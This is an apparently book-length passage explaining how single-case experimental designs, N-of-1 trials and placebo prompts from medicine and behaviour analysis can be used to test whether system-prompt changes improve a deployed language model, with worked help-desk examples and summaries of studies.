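The level moves in the right direction at all three changes. No phase has much of a trend, the two baselines are similar, and so are the two phases with the line. The check for reversal gives 0.56, well under the limit. The changes are fairly immediate at first. The average falls from 2.7 in the last three points of the first baseline to 1.0 in the first three points with the line. The final change is weaker, from 1.7 to 1.0. The phases also overlap too much. Three of the five points in the first phase with the line fall within the first baseline's range of one to four, and four of the five in the last phase fall within the second baseline's range. A strict analyst might not accept this as three demonstrations of an effect. The first baseline is also one point shorter than the 2022 rules require.

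The overlap occurs mostly because each point is based on only a few replies. At a failure rate of 30%, a set of eight replies will contain between one and four forbidden promises 88% of the time. If the line cuts the rate to 10%, 57% of sets will still fall in that range. Robbie's graph was far less noisy because each session contained 180 observations. All his points in the first treatment phase were above the highest point in the baseline, according to Texas State University.

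If each point summarized 40 replies, the two conditions would overlap little. A set of 40 would contain eight or more forbidden promises 94% of the time at the old rate and only 4% of the time at the new one. But 21 points (six in the first baseline and five in each later phase) would require 840 replies. At 20 hard cases a week, collecting them would take 42 weeks, during which the provider might well replace the model. The Clearinghouse sets a minimum number of points but doesn't specify how many observations each should contain, so a deployer has to choose that number. Rerunning saved requests would produce the replies in hours instead of months.

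A test can still be sound when the baseline has a trend. In the worked example that Kratochwill and colleagues use to teach visual analysis, a child has tantrums in an average of 66% of ten-second intervals over 11 baseline sessions, and 70% over the last three. Because the tantrums were becoming more frequent, a sudden fall when treatment starts is more convincing. A trend is a problem when the baseline is already improving, as in the series 12, 8, 5, 3.

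Trained people often disagree about what a graph shows. Lanovaz and Hranchuk (2021), in *Machine learning to analyze single-case graphs*, asked five experts to rate 1,024 simulated AB graphs that varied in length, trend, scatter and size of effect. On average, the experts agreed on 75% of them, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. This is below the 80% minimum that the Clearinghouse sets for agreement between observers who score behaviour directly.

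Agreement can be much higher. In *Machine Learning to Analyze Single-Case Data*, two observers judged whether each of 1,070 graphs of real data showed a clear change, and they agreed on 91%. The real graphs may have been easier to read than deliberately varied simulated ones, and two observers may share habits that five do not.

Both results concern single AB comparisons, so neither measures how well analysts judge a full ABAB graph, where they can look for a pattern that repeats. Researchers also tend to remove the labels from the graphs in such studies. *Agreement between visual inspection and objective analysis methods* lists this as a limitation of its experiment, but reports that earlier studies found that such information had little effect on agreement. None of these studies involved people judging their own prompts, and a team that wrote the line has an obvious reason to see an improvement.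 Such a team would do well to decide in advance what pattern would count as success, and to calculate how often chance alone would produce the result.

### Switching quickly

In an alternating treatments design, the researcher switches conditions every session or every day without waiting for the behaviour to settle. The help desk could use its old prompt on Monday and the prompt with the new line on Tuesday, continuing in a regular or random order. Slow changes then affect both conditions about equally. If the team had switched every day, the steady decline behind the figures 12, 8, 5 and 3 would have favoured the new line far less.

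This design also suits a choice between two wordings. The team could alternate "Quote the policy passage before you promise a refund" with "Pass every refund request to a member of staff" and keep some days for the old prompt. The Clearinghouse treats each pair of conditions as a separate comparison and requires at least five data points per condition for its top rating. It normally allows at most two points in a row under the same condition, but waives this limit when the researcher randomizes the order completely.

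Fast switching works only for treatments that act quickly and whose effects end when they are removed. A new system prompt takes effect at the next request, so prompts are good candidates. A deployer who can run saved requests under both prompts may not need phases. If the prompt changes overnight, a conversation that continues into the next day would be written partly under each prompt. The team can avoid this by letting every conversation keep the prompt it started with.

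### Changes that cannot be undone

Some treatments have permanent effects. Columbia University's example is teaching someone to fish, since the person will still know how after the lessons stop. Athabasca University's *Applied Behavior Analysis* describes a shy child who gets treats for talking to other children. If she makes friends, she may keep talking to them without the treats.

Coding agents can produce the same kind of lasting change. Suppose a team adds "Write a test for every new function" to a project's context file. A month later the project contains hundreds of tests, and the agent may keep imitating them after the team deletes the instruction. A failed reversal would then be very weak evidence about whether the instruction worked.

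A multiple-baseline design avoids the reversal by introducing the treatment at different times in several places. In a study described by Texas State, Ross and Horner tested a programme against bullying in three schools. For ten minutes each day during the lunch break, they counted aggressive acts by two pupils at each school who often bullied others. They started the programme at the first school after two weeks, at the second after four and at the third after six. Each pupil's count dropped shortly after the programme started at their school. A holiday or a change in the weather could explain one of these drops, but it would be a strange coincidence if something unrelated happened at each school just as the programme started there.

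A software firm with three separate projects could add the instruction about tests to one project's context file in week three, another's in week five and the last one's in week seven. If the provider updated the model in week five, results in all three projects would change at once, and the team would see that the update was the cause. This is an advantage over ABAB for anyone whose provider updates the model without warning.

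For this comparison to work, the team has to measure all three projects over the same period, including the ones still waiting. The Clearinghouse requires at least three different starting times and at least six phases. For its top rating, each project's first baseline must also have six data points. Many researchers use too few starting times. *Response Interruption and Redirection for Stereotypy*, a review of studies on a treatment for repetitive behaviour, found 35 cases with a multiple-baseline design, and 29 had only two baselines. Reversal designs were much more common, with 192 of the 277 cases.

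Deployers with only one project or help desk can stagger the treatment across behaviours. The shop's assistant might promise forbidden refunds, invent delivery dates and offer unauthorised discounts. The shop could write an instruction for each problem and add them two weeks apart. Each problem should then become less common only when its own instruction is added. But the behaviours have to be independent, and those of a language model often may not be. Telling the assistant to quote the refund policy could make it check documents more often in general, so it would invent fewer delivery dates before the instruction about them was added. Under the 2010 rules, if one series changes when the treatment reaches another, the evidence can be rated "moderate" at best.

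This design also suits masked visual analysis, which *Waiting for baseline stability in single-case designs* describes as a way to keep analysts from seeing what they hope to see. Somebody else chooses the order of the projects at random, and the analysts try to infer it from the graphs. Three projects have six possible orders, so a random guess would be right 17% of the time. Four projects have 24, so the chance falls to 4%, below the usual threshold of 5%.

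### Changing the dose in steps

A changing-criterion design keeps the treatment in place but repeatedly changes the target. If the behaviour follows each new target, the treatment is probably responsible. *The Changing Criterion Design* (Hartmann and Hall, 1976) illustrates this with a boy in a class for children with behavioural disorders. His teacher gave him nine division problems a day, and the number he completed fell from four to zero during the baseline. The teacher then set a target of two correct answers. If he met it, he could go to recess and play basketball, and if he didn't, he had to keep working until he did.

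The teacher raised the target by one problem each time the boy had met it for three days in a row. To strengthen the demonstration, the teacher held one target for five days instead of three, and later lowered the target by one. The boy's work matched the target on every day but one. General progress in arithmetic could explain why he solved more problems over time, but it is unlikely to explain why he solved exactly one fewer when the target dropped.

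Hartmann and Hall also describe a smoker who paid an escalating fine for each cigarette over a daily limit and earned a small bonus for each one under it. The first limit was 46 a day, and each later limit was 94% of the one before. They advise using a baseline that is stable or getting worse, but admit that this smoker's was neither. They also advise varying the length of the phases, so that natural changes are unlikely to coincide with changes in the target.

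A deployer can test a length limit in a system prompt by changing it several times. The prompt could ask for replies of at most 200 words, then 150, 100, 130 and 60, with several batches of requests run at each limit. If the average length changes with the limit, including the step back up to 130, the instruction controls it. This shows only that the model follows the limit, so the deployer also needs to score the quality of the replies at each limit to find out where shortening them starts to make them worse.

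If Anthropic had tightened its length limits on Claude Code in steps, it might have learned how short the text could get before the code suffered. But the effect was only 3%, so each step would have needed thousands of tasks. The design also doesn't help with the refund problem, because there is no sensible series of targets between making some forbidden promises and making none.

### The cost of removing a prompt that works

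The usual objection to reversal designs is that withdrawing an effective treatment harms the person it was helping. Texas State's example is a treatment that reduces self-injury in a child with an intellectual disability. It would be unethical to bring the injuries back just to show that the treatment works. Likewise, a deployer who removes a good line from a live system prompt deliberately gives some users worse service.

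If the line cuts forbidden promises at the help desk from 30% to 10% of hard cases, removing it for 40 such cases will produce about eight extra promises. The shop can honour them and count the refunds as a cost of the test. The first baseline adds no extra promises, because those customers would have got the old prompt anyway. An ABAB design also ends with the line back in place.

The objection also depends on the line working, which the team doesn't know until it has run the test. Anthropic's length limits had passed the company's first tests, yet Claude Code's users were better off without them. A team that never withdraws a prompt will keep the harmful ones too.

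For an assistant that answers questions about medicines, eight extra failures could injure someone, so the team should test on saved requests, where no user sees the replies. If the behaviour appears only in live use, the team can introduce the change at one site after another, without removing it from any. Staggering also has a drawback, because the last site waits longest for a change that may help. If the early sites improve sharply, the team may have to stop the experiment, give everyone the change and accept weaker evidence.

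## Randomised trials in a single case: random order, blinding and placebo prompts

A team that runs an ABAB test usually chooses when to switch prompts and knows which prompt is live. Both can bias the result, because the team may restore the line it is testing just after a bad week, and may judge the replies more kindly once the line is back. Physicians who test a drug on one patient face the same two problems, so they randomise the order of the treatments and, where possible, hide that order from the patient and themselves until the trial is over.

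### The N-of-1 trial

The modern version of the design began with a man whose asthma was badly controlled despite three drugs. His doctors at McMaster University in Canada wanted to know whether one of them, theophylline, was helping him. *The history and development of N of 1 trials* (Mirza, Punja and colleagues, 2017) describes how he took theophylline for one period and a placebo for another, repeated the pair, and kept a diary of his symptoms. He ended the trial early, after the second pair, because the answer was already clear to him and his clinician. When the doctors unblinded the trial, they found that he had been much worse on theophylline. He stopped taking it, and his asthma stayed under better control on a lower dose of steroids.

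If theophylline had made no difference, the results would still have been in the same direction in both pairs half the time. The case is convincing because the difference was large and the improvement lasted.

*Determining Optimal Therapy* (Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues, 1986) presented the method as an answer to the bias in everyday prescribing. In the standard form, set out in *A clinician's guide for conducting randomized trials in individual patients*, the patient goes through several pairs of periods, each with one period on the drug and one on a matched placebo, in random order. Neither the patient nor the clinician knows which is which. At the help desk, a pair could be two weeks, with a coin toss to decide which week's prompt includes the line about quoting the refund policy.

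The design suits only some problems. Wegman, van der Windt and colleagues (2006), in *Conducting research in individual patients*, list three conditions: real doubt about the treatment, a complaint that is chronic or recurring, and a treatment that starts working quickly and stops working soon after the patient gives it up. An acute infection would clear up before the trial ended. Kravitz and Duan (2022), in *Conduct and Implementation of Personalized Trials in Research and Practice*, call bisphosphonates, a class of bone drug, terrible candidates because they stay in the body so long. Most prompts suit the design well, because they act at once and the problems they address recur, as when customers ask for refunds every week. But if a shop rewrites its refund policy every few days, the problem is not stable enough to test this way.

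Each period also has to be long enough for the problem to appear. *N of 1 trials and the optimal individualisation of drug treatments* points out that a migraine trial needs periods long enough for an attack to occur. With 20 hard cases a week, a one-day period at the help desk would contain about three, and the assistant would get all three right a third of the time even without the line.

Few doctors run these trials, although one prominent ranking of medical evidence puts them at its top level. The McMaster group set up a service that completed 57 trials within two years. According to Mirza and colleagues, 88% gave a definite answer and 39% of physicians changed their treatment plan as a result. The service closed anyway as interest faded. Pharmacists found it laborious to prepare matching drugs and placebos, and clinicians lacked the time. Trials that compared this approach with ordinary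 care generally did not find convincing benefits for patients. The practical obstacles are much smaller for a deployer, who can write a placebo prompt in a few minutes and let software switch between prompts.

### What random order and washout add to ABAB

With random order, the tester doesn't choose when to change the prompt. A team that follows a coin toss can't wait for an unusually bad week to add its line, so regression to the mean no longer systematically favours the line.

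Pure chance can produce poor schedules, though. Kravitz and Duan give the example AAAABBAA, in which three quarters of the trial goes to one treatment, mostly at the start. They recommend drawing at random from a short list of balanced orders. For four periods, the list could be ABAB, ABBA, BAAB and BABA, or only ABBA and BAAB, so that a steady trend distorts the comparison less.

The falling series 12, 8, 5, 3 shows why. If the line does nothing, the order ABAB still gives totals of 17 without it and 11 with it. In ABBA the totals are 15 and 13, and in BAAB they are 13 and 15. The bias is much smaller in these two orders, and the random choice between them determines which prompt it favours. If the decline is a straight line, such as 12, 9, 6, 3, both orders remove the bias completely.

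Drawing the order at random also lets the team calculate how often chance alone would produce its result, because it knows every order that could have been drawn. Wegman and colleagues chose five pairs on the basis of this calculation. A treatment with no effect would still come out ahead in all of four pairs 6% of the time, but in all of five pairs only 3% of the time.

Washout is a way to deal with effects that outlast a treatment and can spoil the reversal in an ABAB test. A physician can leave a gap between treatments, usually some multiple of the time the body takes to clear half the drug. The two-week gap was too short for the patient whose depression returned on semaglutide. Kravitz and Duan also describe an "analytical" washout, in which the patient switches treatments without a gap and the analyst gives less weight to measurements taken soon after the switch. A gap leaves the patient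 untreated for a time, while an analytical washout fails if the periods are too short for the drug to wear off at all.

### The SAMSON trial

Many people stop taking statins, which lower cholesterol, because of muscle pain or tiredness. Yet placebo-controlled trials with more than 80,000 participants had found no more symptoms on statins than on placebo. To try to explain this contradiction, the SAMSON trial tested people who were sure that statins made them ill. The main results are in Wood, Howard and Finegold (2020), *N-of-1 Trial of a Statin, Placebo, or No Treatment*, and the full report is Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021), *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*.

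The trial enrolled 60 patients who had abandoned statins because of symptoms that began within two weeks of starting them. Each patient received 12 bottles, one for each month. Four contained atorvastatin, four contained placebo tablets that looked the same, and four were empty. A statistician put the bottles in random order, which the rest of the staff did not know. Patients could see when a bottle was empty, but they could not tell the statin from the placebo. Every day they scored their symptoms on a phone app from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable). If the symptoms became intolerable, they could stop the tablets for the rest of that month. Of the 60 patients, 49 completed the 12 months.

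The mean score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 in placebo months and 16.3 in statin months. Both tablets clearly made the patients feel worse than no tablet did, but the difference between statin and placebo could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.39).

The researchers summarised this as a "nocebo ratio", after the nocebo effect, in which people feel ill because they expect to. It divides the rise in symptoms on placebo by the rise on statins:

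(15.4 − 8.0) ÷ (16.3 − 8.0) = 7.4 ÷ 8.3 ≈ 0.89

The published figure is 0.90, and the small difference comes from rounding. Placebo tablets caused about 90% of the extra symptoms that statin tablets did.

The original plan to calculate a ratio for each patient failed because some patients felt about the same on statins as on nothing, or better. A patient who scored 10 without tablets, 14 on placebo and 11 on the statin would have a ratio of 4/1, or 4. If the statin score were 9, the ratio would be 4/−1, or −4. The planned calculation gave 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7, which is too wide to be useful. An independent statistician advised pooling the scores before dividing. Howard and colleagues report both results and call their original method flawed. The change came after patients had begun to finish the trial, which would normally be suspicious, but the three mean scores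 lead to the same conclusion without any ratio.

The symptoms were real and sometimes severe enough that patients stopped early, in 46 of 213 statin months (22%) and 38 of 221 placebo months (17%). Symptom scores fell by more than half within three days of stopping on 50% of occasions after a statin and 60% after a placebo.

Many of these patients could have run a careful ABAB test on themselves, stopping the statin, recovering, restarting it and relapsing. The result would have replicated, but they would have wrongly concluded that the drug itself caused their symptoms. For the same reason, when a side effect returns after a patient knowingly restarts a drug, the doctor may learn only that taking a tablet brings it on.

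Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 patients were taking statins again and four more planned to. Of the 25 who had decided against it, 18 gave side effects as the reason. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have restarted without the trial, but none of the patients intended to when they joined. The trial covered one drug at one dose and only symptoms that appear early. The averages don't rule out a reaction to the statin itself in some patients. One patient withdrew after extreme symptoms in two of three statin months.

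Scores in statin months and months without tablets differed by 8.3 points. Taking the tablets caused that difference, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to the statin. Comparing a treatment with nothing shows that the treatment as a whole had an effect, but not which part of it was responsible. To find that out, the trial needed the placebo months, which kept everything except the statin. It also needed the months with empty bottles, because with only statin and placebo months, similar scores could have meant that these patients had aches all the time, as one of them did.

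### Placebo prompts

Comparing the system prompt with and without the new line can't tell the help-desk team whether quoting the policy passage itself reduces forbidden promises. The line "Quote the policy passage before you promise a refund" also makes the prompt longer, mentions refunds and tells the assistant to do something before it promises anything. Any of these might reduce forbidden promises.

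A placebo prompt leaves out the supposed active ingredient and keeps as much of the rest as possible. In place of the real line, the team could use "Quote the opening hours before you promise a refund", which has the same number of words and the same structure, and still calls for a quotation before a promise. Suppose the assistant makes forbidden promises in 30% of hard cases with no added line, 28% with the placebo and 10% with the real line. Most of the reduction then comes from quoting the policy passage in particular. If the figures were 30%, 12% and 10%, a SAMSON-style ratio would be (30 − 12) ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.9, and the team would have learned that having to quote almost anything first produces most of the reduction.

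If the shop only wants fewer forbidden promises, the comparison with no line answers its question. Kravitz and Duan make a similar point about patients, who often want to know a treatment's overall effect, including any part that comes from expectation. The ingredient matters when someone explains why the prompt works, recommends it to others or wants to shorten it. A deployer who pays to send 2,000 tokens of philosophy with every request has good reason to find out whether two sentences would work as well.

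In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, İşcan (2026) tested a prompt of this philosophical kind. It told a coding model to work like a follower of Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances when scientists try to refute their own theories. The model had to state a hypothesis about the program, attack it with severe tests and revise. One control prompt gave general programming advice of the same length. Another had the Popperian headings with nothing under them. İşcan scored the programs by running them against tests.

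A very small model, with half a billion parameters, attempted 164 problems eight times each. It solved 34.8% of them at least once with no added prompt and 56.7% with the full Popperian prompt. It also solved 56.7% with the bare headings, and the placebo scored only 2.4 points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some structure in the prompt seems to have helped this model a great deal, but there is no sign that Popper's method added anything. Because a problem counted as solved if any of the eight attempts succeeded, the scores don't show how much a user who gets one answer would gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 95% and 97% in all four conditions, which left almost no room for any prompt to help.

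A placebo can also test whether a prompt's length is hiding the benefit of its advice. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) tested model-written "skills", which are packaged instructions for a type of task. Models passed 68.3% of tests with no skill and 67.5% with one. If the advice helped but the extra text got in the way, useless text of the same length should have done clearly worse than the skill. Models given guidance on office supplies as a placebo passed 66.9%, 0.6 points lower than with the skill (interval from 2.2 points higher to 3.4 lower), so the experiment gave no evidence that the advice helped.

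The choice of placebo determines what a trial tests. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) compared published skills with general advice on the same activity. For a skill on a news agency's house style, the placebo was advice on news writing that contained none of the rules under test. One model applied the rule about the word "over" in 15 of 43 pieces with the placebo, against 1 without it. The advice had apparently led the model to apply conventions it had already learned. A trial with this kind of placebo tests whether specific rules add anything to general advice. A tester who wants a placebo that cannot help has to take it from an unrelated activity.

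A tester can make a placebo from structured text by keeping the form and scrambling the content. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) did this with a prompt for a simulated user, which listed personal facts and the conditions for revealing each one. The placebo kept the conditions in place and moved the facts around, so the length stayed exactly the same. Moving the conditions instead would have made the prompt look fake by breaking the progression from shallow to deep facts, which was intact in 97 of 100 lists before that change and in none after it. But a scrambled list contains false statements, which may do harm. If a shop tested its refund table against one with the wrong deadlines, the real table would look better than it is.

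### A supportive message and its shuffled copy

Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, tested whether kind words change what a model does when it keeps failing, using several controls at once. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, 50 tasks and a command-line tool that always returned an error. Once the model had tried at least five times and its uncertainty about the next token had risen well above normal, the software inserted a message as if from the user. Each task ran under six conditions, for 300 runs in all.

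The supportive message told the model that the failure was not its fault, that it could stop or try something else, and that either choice was fine. The shuffled copy had the same words in random order. A technical message suggested a problem with permissions and recommended another approach. The other two versions swapped the tone. One gave the technical content in the first person ("I notice"), and the other gave the supportive content as an impersonal system notice.

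| Message | Average attempts | Runs in which the model gave up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 33.4 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 32.7 | 12% |
| Supportive, impersonal | 31.0 | 14% |
| Supportive, first person | 26.7 | 36% |
| Supportive, first person, shuffled | 33.3 | 8% |

The first and fifth rows alone would be another comparison of a message with no message. The shuffled copy shows that neither the interruption nor the vocabulary was enough to produce the effect. Santana and Vico also measured the model's attention (the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text feeds into the next token). The shuffled message received more attention than any other, so the model was not ignoring it.

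They conclude that the effect requires both supportive content and a first-person speaker. The evidence that both are needed is weaker than the table suggests. A test of whether the two reinforce each other was barely statistically significant for the number of attempts (p = 0.046) and not significant for giving up (p = 0.107).

The model may simply have responded to the most direct permission to stop, and kindness may have had little effect, as Santana and Vico partly acknowledge. The first-person message includes "You can stop if you want", the impersonal one includes "The option to stop is available", and the technical messages don't mention stopping. A blunt "You can stop if you want" with no reassurance would test this explanation, but none of the six conditions used it. Each condition also used only one wording, so another supportive message might do better or worse.

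### The three axioms

*I Added 3 Axioms to Claude's System Prompt*, a web post by the developer YuudaiIkoma, makes a much larger claim on much less evidence. It reports that three abstract mathematical statements about relations between dimensions gave Claude's answers more depth. The developer built a tool that sends the same question to two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 at the same moment. This is better than comparing impressions from before and after adding the statements, because nothing else can change in between.

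The control was weak because the two prompts differed in more than the axioms. One copy had the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The other had about 2,000 tokens, containing the axioms, a reasoning protocol and a ban on the theory's jargon. The post attributes the difference in answers to the axioms, but the protocol alone might have produced more searching answers, and the ban might have led Claude to use everyday images. The developer concedes that the test did not separate the effect of the axioms from that of a long prompt, and that it used no benchmarks and few questions.

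The axioms may have affected the second copy's answers. When asked why people can't know their own lifespan, it compared a person to a point on a line that would have to leave the line to see all of it, which sounds like a text about dimensions. Whether this answer is deeper than a list of biological and medical reasons is a matter of taste, and the post's only judge is the person who wrote the prompt.

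A better test would compare the original prompt with a version that keeps the protocol and the jargon ban but replaces the axioms with three equally abstract statements on another subject. People who had not seen either prompt would choose the better answer. If they liked the answers from both versions equally and preferred them to answers from the one-sentence prompt, the protocol, the ban or the length of the prompt would explain that preference better than the axioms would.

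### Who can be blind, and how blinding fails

Nobody can blind the model, because it has to read the prompt for the prompt to work. The people around it are another matter.

The person running the test can influence it by retrying a reply that looks odd, discarding a conversation that crashed or repairing a tool halfway through. If they know which prompt is running, these small decisions may favour one prompt. Software can assign the prompts at random under neutral labels such as X and Y, and a colleague can keep the key until the results are final, as the statistician did in SAMSON. The team should also count the failures under each label. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* reports 108 failed calls with the skill and 119 without it in one test, so readers can see that failures did not fall mainly on one side.

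Users' expectations can also affect the results. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told one group that a word-puzzle help system was adaptive and told another group that it was not. The system was not adaptive for either group, but the first group expected to do better. Customers who read "Try our improved assistant" might ask clearer questions or forgive more mistakes, so the shop should announce nothing or tell everybody the same thing. Staff who use an assistant all day may recognise a new prompt by its style, even if the shop doesn't mention the change. Users' expectations cannot affect the wording of saved requests, because these were written before the test began.

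Scorers are usually the easiest people to blind. Someone else removes the dates and labels from the replies, gives each reply a random number and mixes the replies from the two conditions. The scorers finish before anyone looks up which condition each reply came from.

The replies can still reveal the condition. If the line works as intended, the assistant will quote the refund policy, and a scorer who knows about the test will spot the quotation. In Santana and Vico's experiment, models that gave up after the impersonal notice wrote things like "The system notice says the difficulty is recognized", while those that had received the first-person message often began with "Understood" or "I understand". One person, who knew the conditions, classified all 43 of these closing messages and judged every one a deliberate decision to stop. Santana and Vico list this as a limitation, though it doesn't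 affect the count of how often the model gave up.

The same cues can mislead automated scorers. İşcan used a language model to judge the Popperian prompt, and it gave 10 of 20 points for substance to an output that contained only the Popperian labels.

To limit the damage, the help-desk team can ask scorers a narrow question, such as whether the reply promises a refund, instead of which reply is better. It can also black out quoted passages, as long as the promise remains visible. The placebo line about opening hours helps too, because replies under both prompts will then contain a quotation. A scorer who knows what the real line says could still tell the replies apart, so it is better to recruit one who doesn't.

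Scorers can also guess the condition of each reply after scoring it. With two equally common conditions, 27 or more correct guesses out of 40 would happen by luck only 2% of the time. But if the line works and scorers assume that the good replies came from it, they will guess well even when they are properly blinded.

### Whether any prompt is inert

An inert prompt may not exist, because every word in a prompt enters the model's calculation, whereas a sugar pill has no known effect on cholesterol. The evidence supports this objection to placebo prompts.

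Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, asked ten models to choose between pairs of short options on 110 questions, several times each. They scored how closely the frequencies of each model's choices matched its usual ones, with 1 meaning identical. Repeating the test under the same generic prompt gave 0.979, so noise alone lowers the score slightly. Replacing the prompt with 529 unrelated words about ocean currents lowered the score to 0.954, and replacing it with the model's own description of itself lowered it to 0.918. Measured from 0.979, the drop from the ocean text was about two fifths as large as the drop from the self-description. Anyone who tested only the self-description would have attributed the whole drop to its content.

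Having no prompt is also a condition with its own effects. When Babu and colleagues removed the generic prompt and sent only the question, the score was 0.960, about as far from the usual choices as with the ocean text.

Medicine has a milder version of the same problem. In one trial by Wegman and colleagues, a patient who was used to tablets received capsules so that two painkillers would look alike, and then complained of stomach trouble on both drugs. The gelatine in the capsules may have been the cause.

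A placebo can be useful without being inert, but it has to share everything with the tested prompt except the supposed ingredient, and the team has to know what the placebo itself does. SAMSON's placebo nearly doubled the patients' symptoms, and it was informative because the researchers could compare it with empty bottles.

A placebo prompt that does harm is a serious problem because it can make a useless prompt look effective. Suppose the assistant makes forbidden promises in 30% of hard cases with no added line, 40% with a shuffled line that confuses it, and 30% with the real line. The real line beats the placebo by ten points but does no better than adding nothing. To guard against this, İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, requires a prompt to do better than no intervention before a comparison with the placebo counts as evidence for its content. In one of these tests, small coding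 models retried 40 problems they had failed to solve. They solved 10 when the prompt contained real information about their errors and 12 when it had the same form without that information. İşcan does not conclude that the two are equivalent, because the study did not test for equivalence.

A second placebo of a different kind is an easy precaution. Babu and colleagues used descriptions of everyday scenes as well as the text about ocean currents, and the scenes moved the models somewhat further, to 0.943. The help-desk team could test an instruction about the layout of delivery dates as well as its line about opening hours. If the refund line does clearly better than both placebos and the unchanged prompt, a quirk of one placebo is unlikely to explain the result.

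## How a language model differs from a patient

Reversal designs and N-of-1 trials spread their conditions over time because a patient cannot take a drug and its placebo in the same week and say how each one felt. But the help-desk team can send a language model the same saved conversation with and without the line about quoting the refund policy, and have both replies within a minute. This difference supports a strong objection to testing prompts in phases at all.

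### The argument against phases

The objection rests on four premises:

1. A fresh session carries nothing over from earlier ones.
2. Both prompts can run at the same time on the same inputs.
3. Both prompts reach the same model.
4. The test inputs represent the deployment's real work.

If all four hold, the best test is an interleaved test, which sends every saved request under both prompts, with the runs mixed in random order.

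Pairing keeps differences between requests from affecting the comparison. Suppose half of the hard cases come from mildly persistent customers and half from very insistent ones. The assistant makes a forbidden promise to the first group 10% of the time and to the second 50% of the time. One phase of an ABAB test might contain 25 insistent customers out of 40, and the next phase 15. The expected number of forbidden promises would then fall from 14 to 10 even if the new line did nothing. In an interleaved test, every conversation is run both with and without the new line, so the mix of customers is identical.

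Interleaving the two prompts also keeps changes over time from biasing the comparison. If the provider changes something at noon, the change affects both prompts about equally. An ABAB test has only three changes of condition to help rule out coincidence, while an interleaved test of 200 requests has 200 separate comparisons. The interleaved test can also finish in an hour without giving any customer a worse reply.

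So when the premises hold, phases only add noise and delay. But some deployments violate them.

### What lasts from one conversation to the next

The premise that each session starts fresh is true for a bare call to a model, because the model has no memory between calls. Switching prompts therefore requires no washout period for the model itself. Any carryover comes from what the software and the users retain from earlier sessions.

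Some assistants save notes about each user and add them to later conversations. If the help-desk assistant writes "Explained the refund policy to this customer" while the new line is in place, that note will still be in the prompt after the team removes the line. In a long session, the model also rereads its own earlier replies, and after ten that quote the policy, it may imitate them and keep quoting it. Coding agents leave files behind. An agent that was told to write tests may keep copying the existing ones after the instruction is removed.

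A tester can undo all of this by starting every run from the same saved copy of the memory and files, whereas a physician can't return a patient to an earlier condition. When the change accumulates slowly, the tester can also give each prompt its own copy of the project and let the two copies develop side by side for a month. This measures the long-term effect of a context file, which can't be measured if everything is reset after each task.

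Users are harder to reset than the model. Customers who have learned that the assistant asks for an order number may start to give it unprompted, and keep doing so when the old prompt returns. Replaying saved requests avoids this problem because the customers' words are fixed, but it can't show any benefit that comes from customers changing how they write.

### Conversations that can't run twice

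A saved conversation is a fair test only up to the reply that the team wants to compare, because the customer's next message responded to what the old assistant had said. For example, "But you just promised me a refund" makes no sense after a reply that promised nothing.

The team can score a single reply, or continue the conversation with a second model playing the customer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an August update to the models in ChatGPT, describes tests with simulated users who respond to what the model says. OpenAI uses them partly because some problems may appear only in long exchanges. Using a simulated customer adds the assumption that it behaves like a real one, but it may give up sooner or argue differently.

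Running the same conversation under both prompts also causes problems when the assistant can take actions. An assistant that can issue refunds would pay some customers twice, so the team needs to test it with a copy of the payment system that records refunds without issuing them.

### Whether both prompts reach the same model

A model's name doesn't reliably identify which model is answering. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to the August version in ChatGPT but the July version in Codex, the company's coding tool. Free users got a new default model the same day. That model and the August version of Sol replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI had already updated in May and June. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 84% of the original version's replies complied with OpenAI's safety policy, compared with 85% after the May update and 97% after the June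 one.

Developers who pay for direct access can usually request a fixed version. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked whether such versions stay fixed. Every hour for over four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers compared averages over consecutive 24-hour windows and flagged only large changes.

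The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the ten providers. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. No provider confirmed a particular change. Two said they could not share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware or software.

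Endpoints averaged 0.86 suspected changes per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an ABAB test with four two-week phases would have about a 12% chance of including at least one. At Fireworks, the provider with the highest rate, the chance would be 29%.

Chauvin and colleagues estimate that a deployer can check for changes to the model every hour for 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities that these checks need. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method for the rest. It searches for inputs whose outputs shift sharply after even a tiny change to the model, then sends those inputs repeatedly and compares the replies.

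#### Changes over the day and the week

A model's performance might also rise and fall without any lasting change. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score was 0.63 out of 1, with no trend over the three months. Regular cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation in the ten-reply averages and together moved the score by up to 0.14.

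Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may use cheaper methods when their servers are busy, but the study did not test this. Their results also fit the theory only partly. A daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends should produce cycles of 21 and 28 hours, but they found cycles of 21 and 31 hours. Chauvin and colleagues tracked the same version of GPT-4o over the same months and detected no change, but comparing whole days would average out most of a daily rhythm, so their result doesn't rule one out. The evidence for the cycle comes from one problem and one model, so other tasks may not show it.

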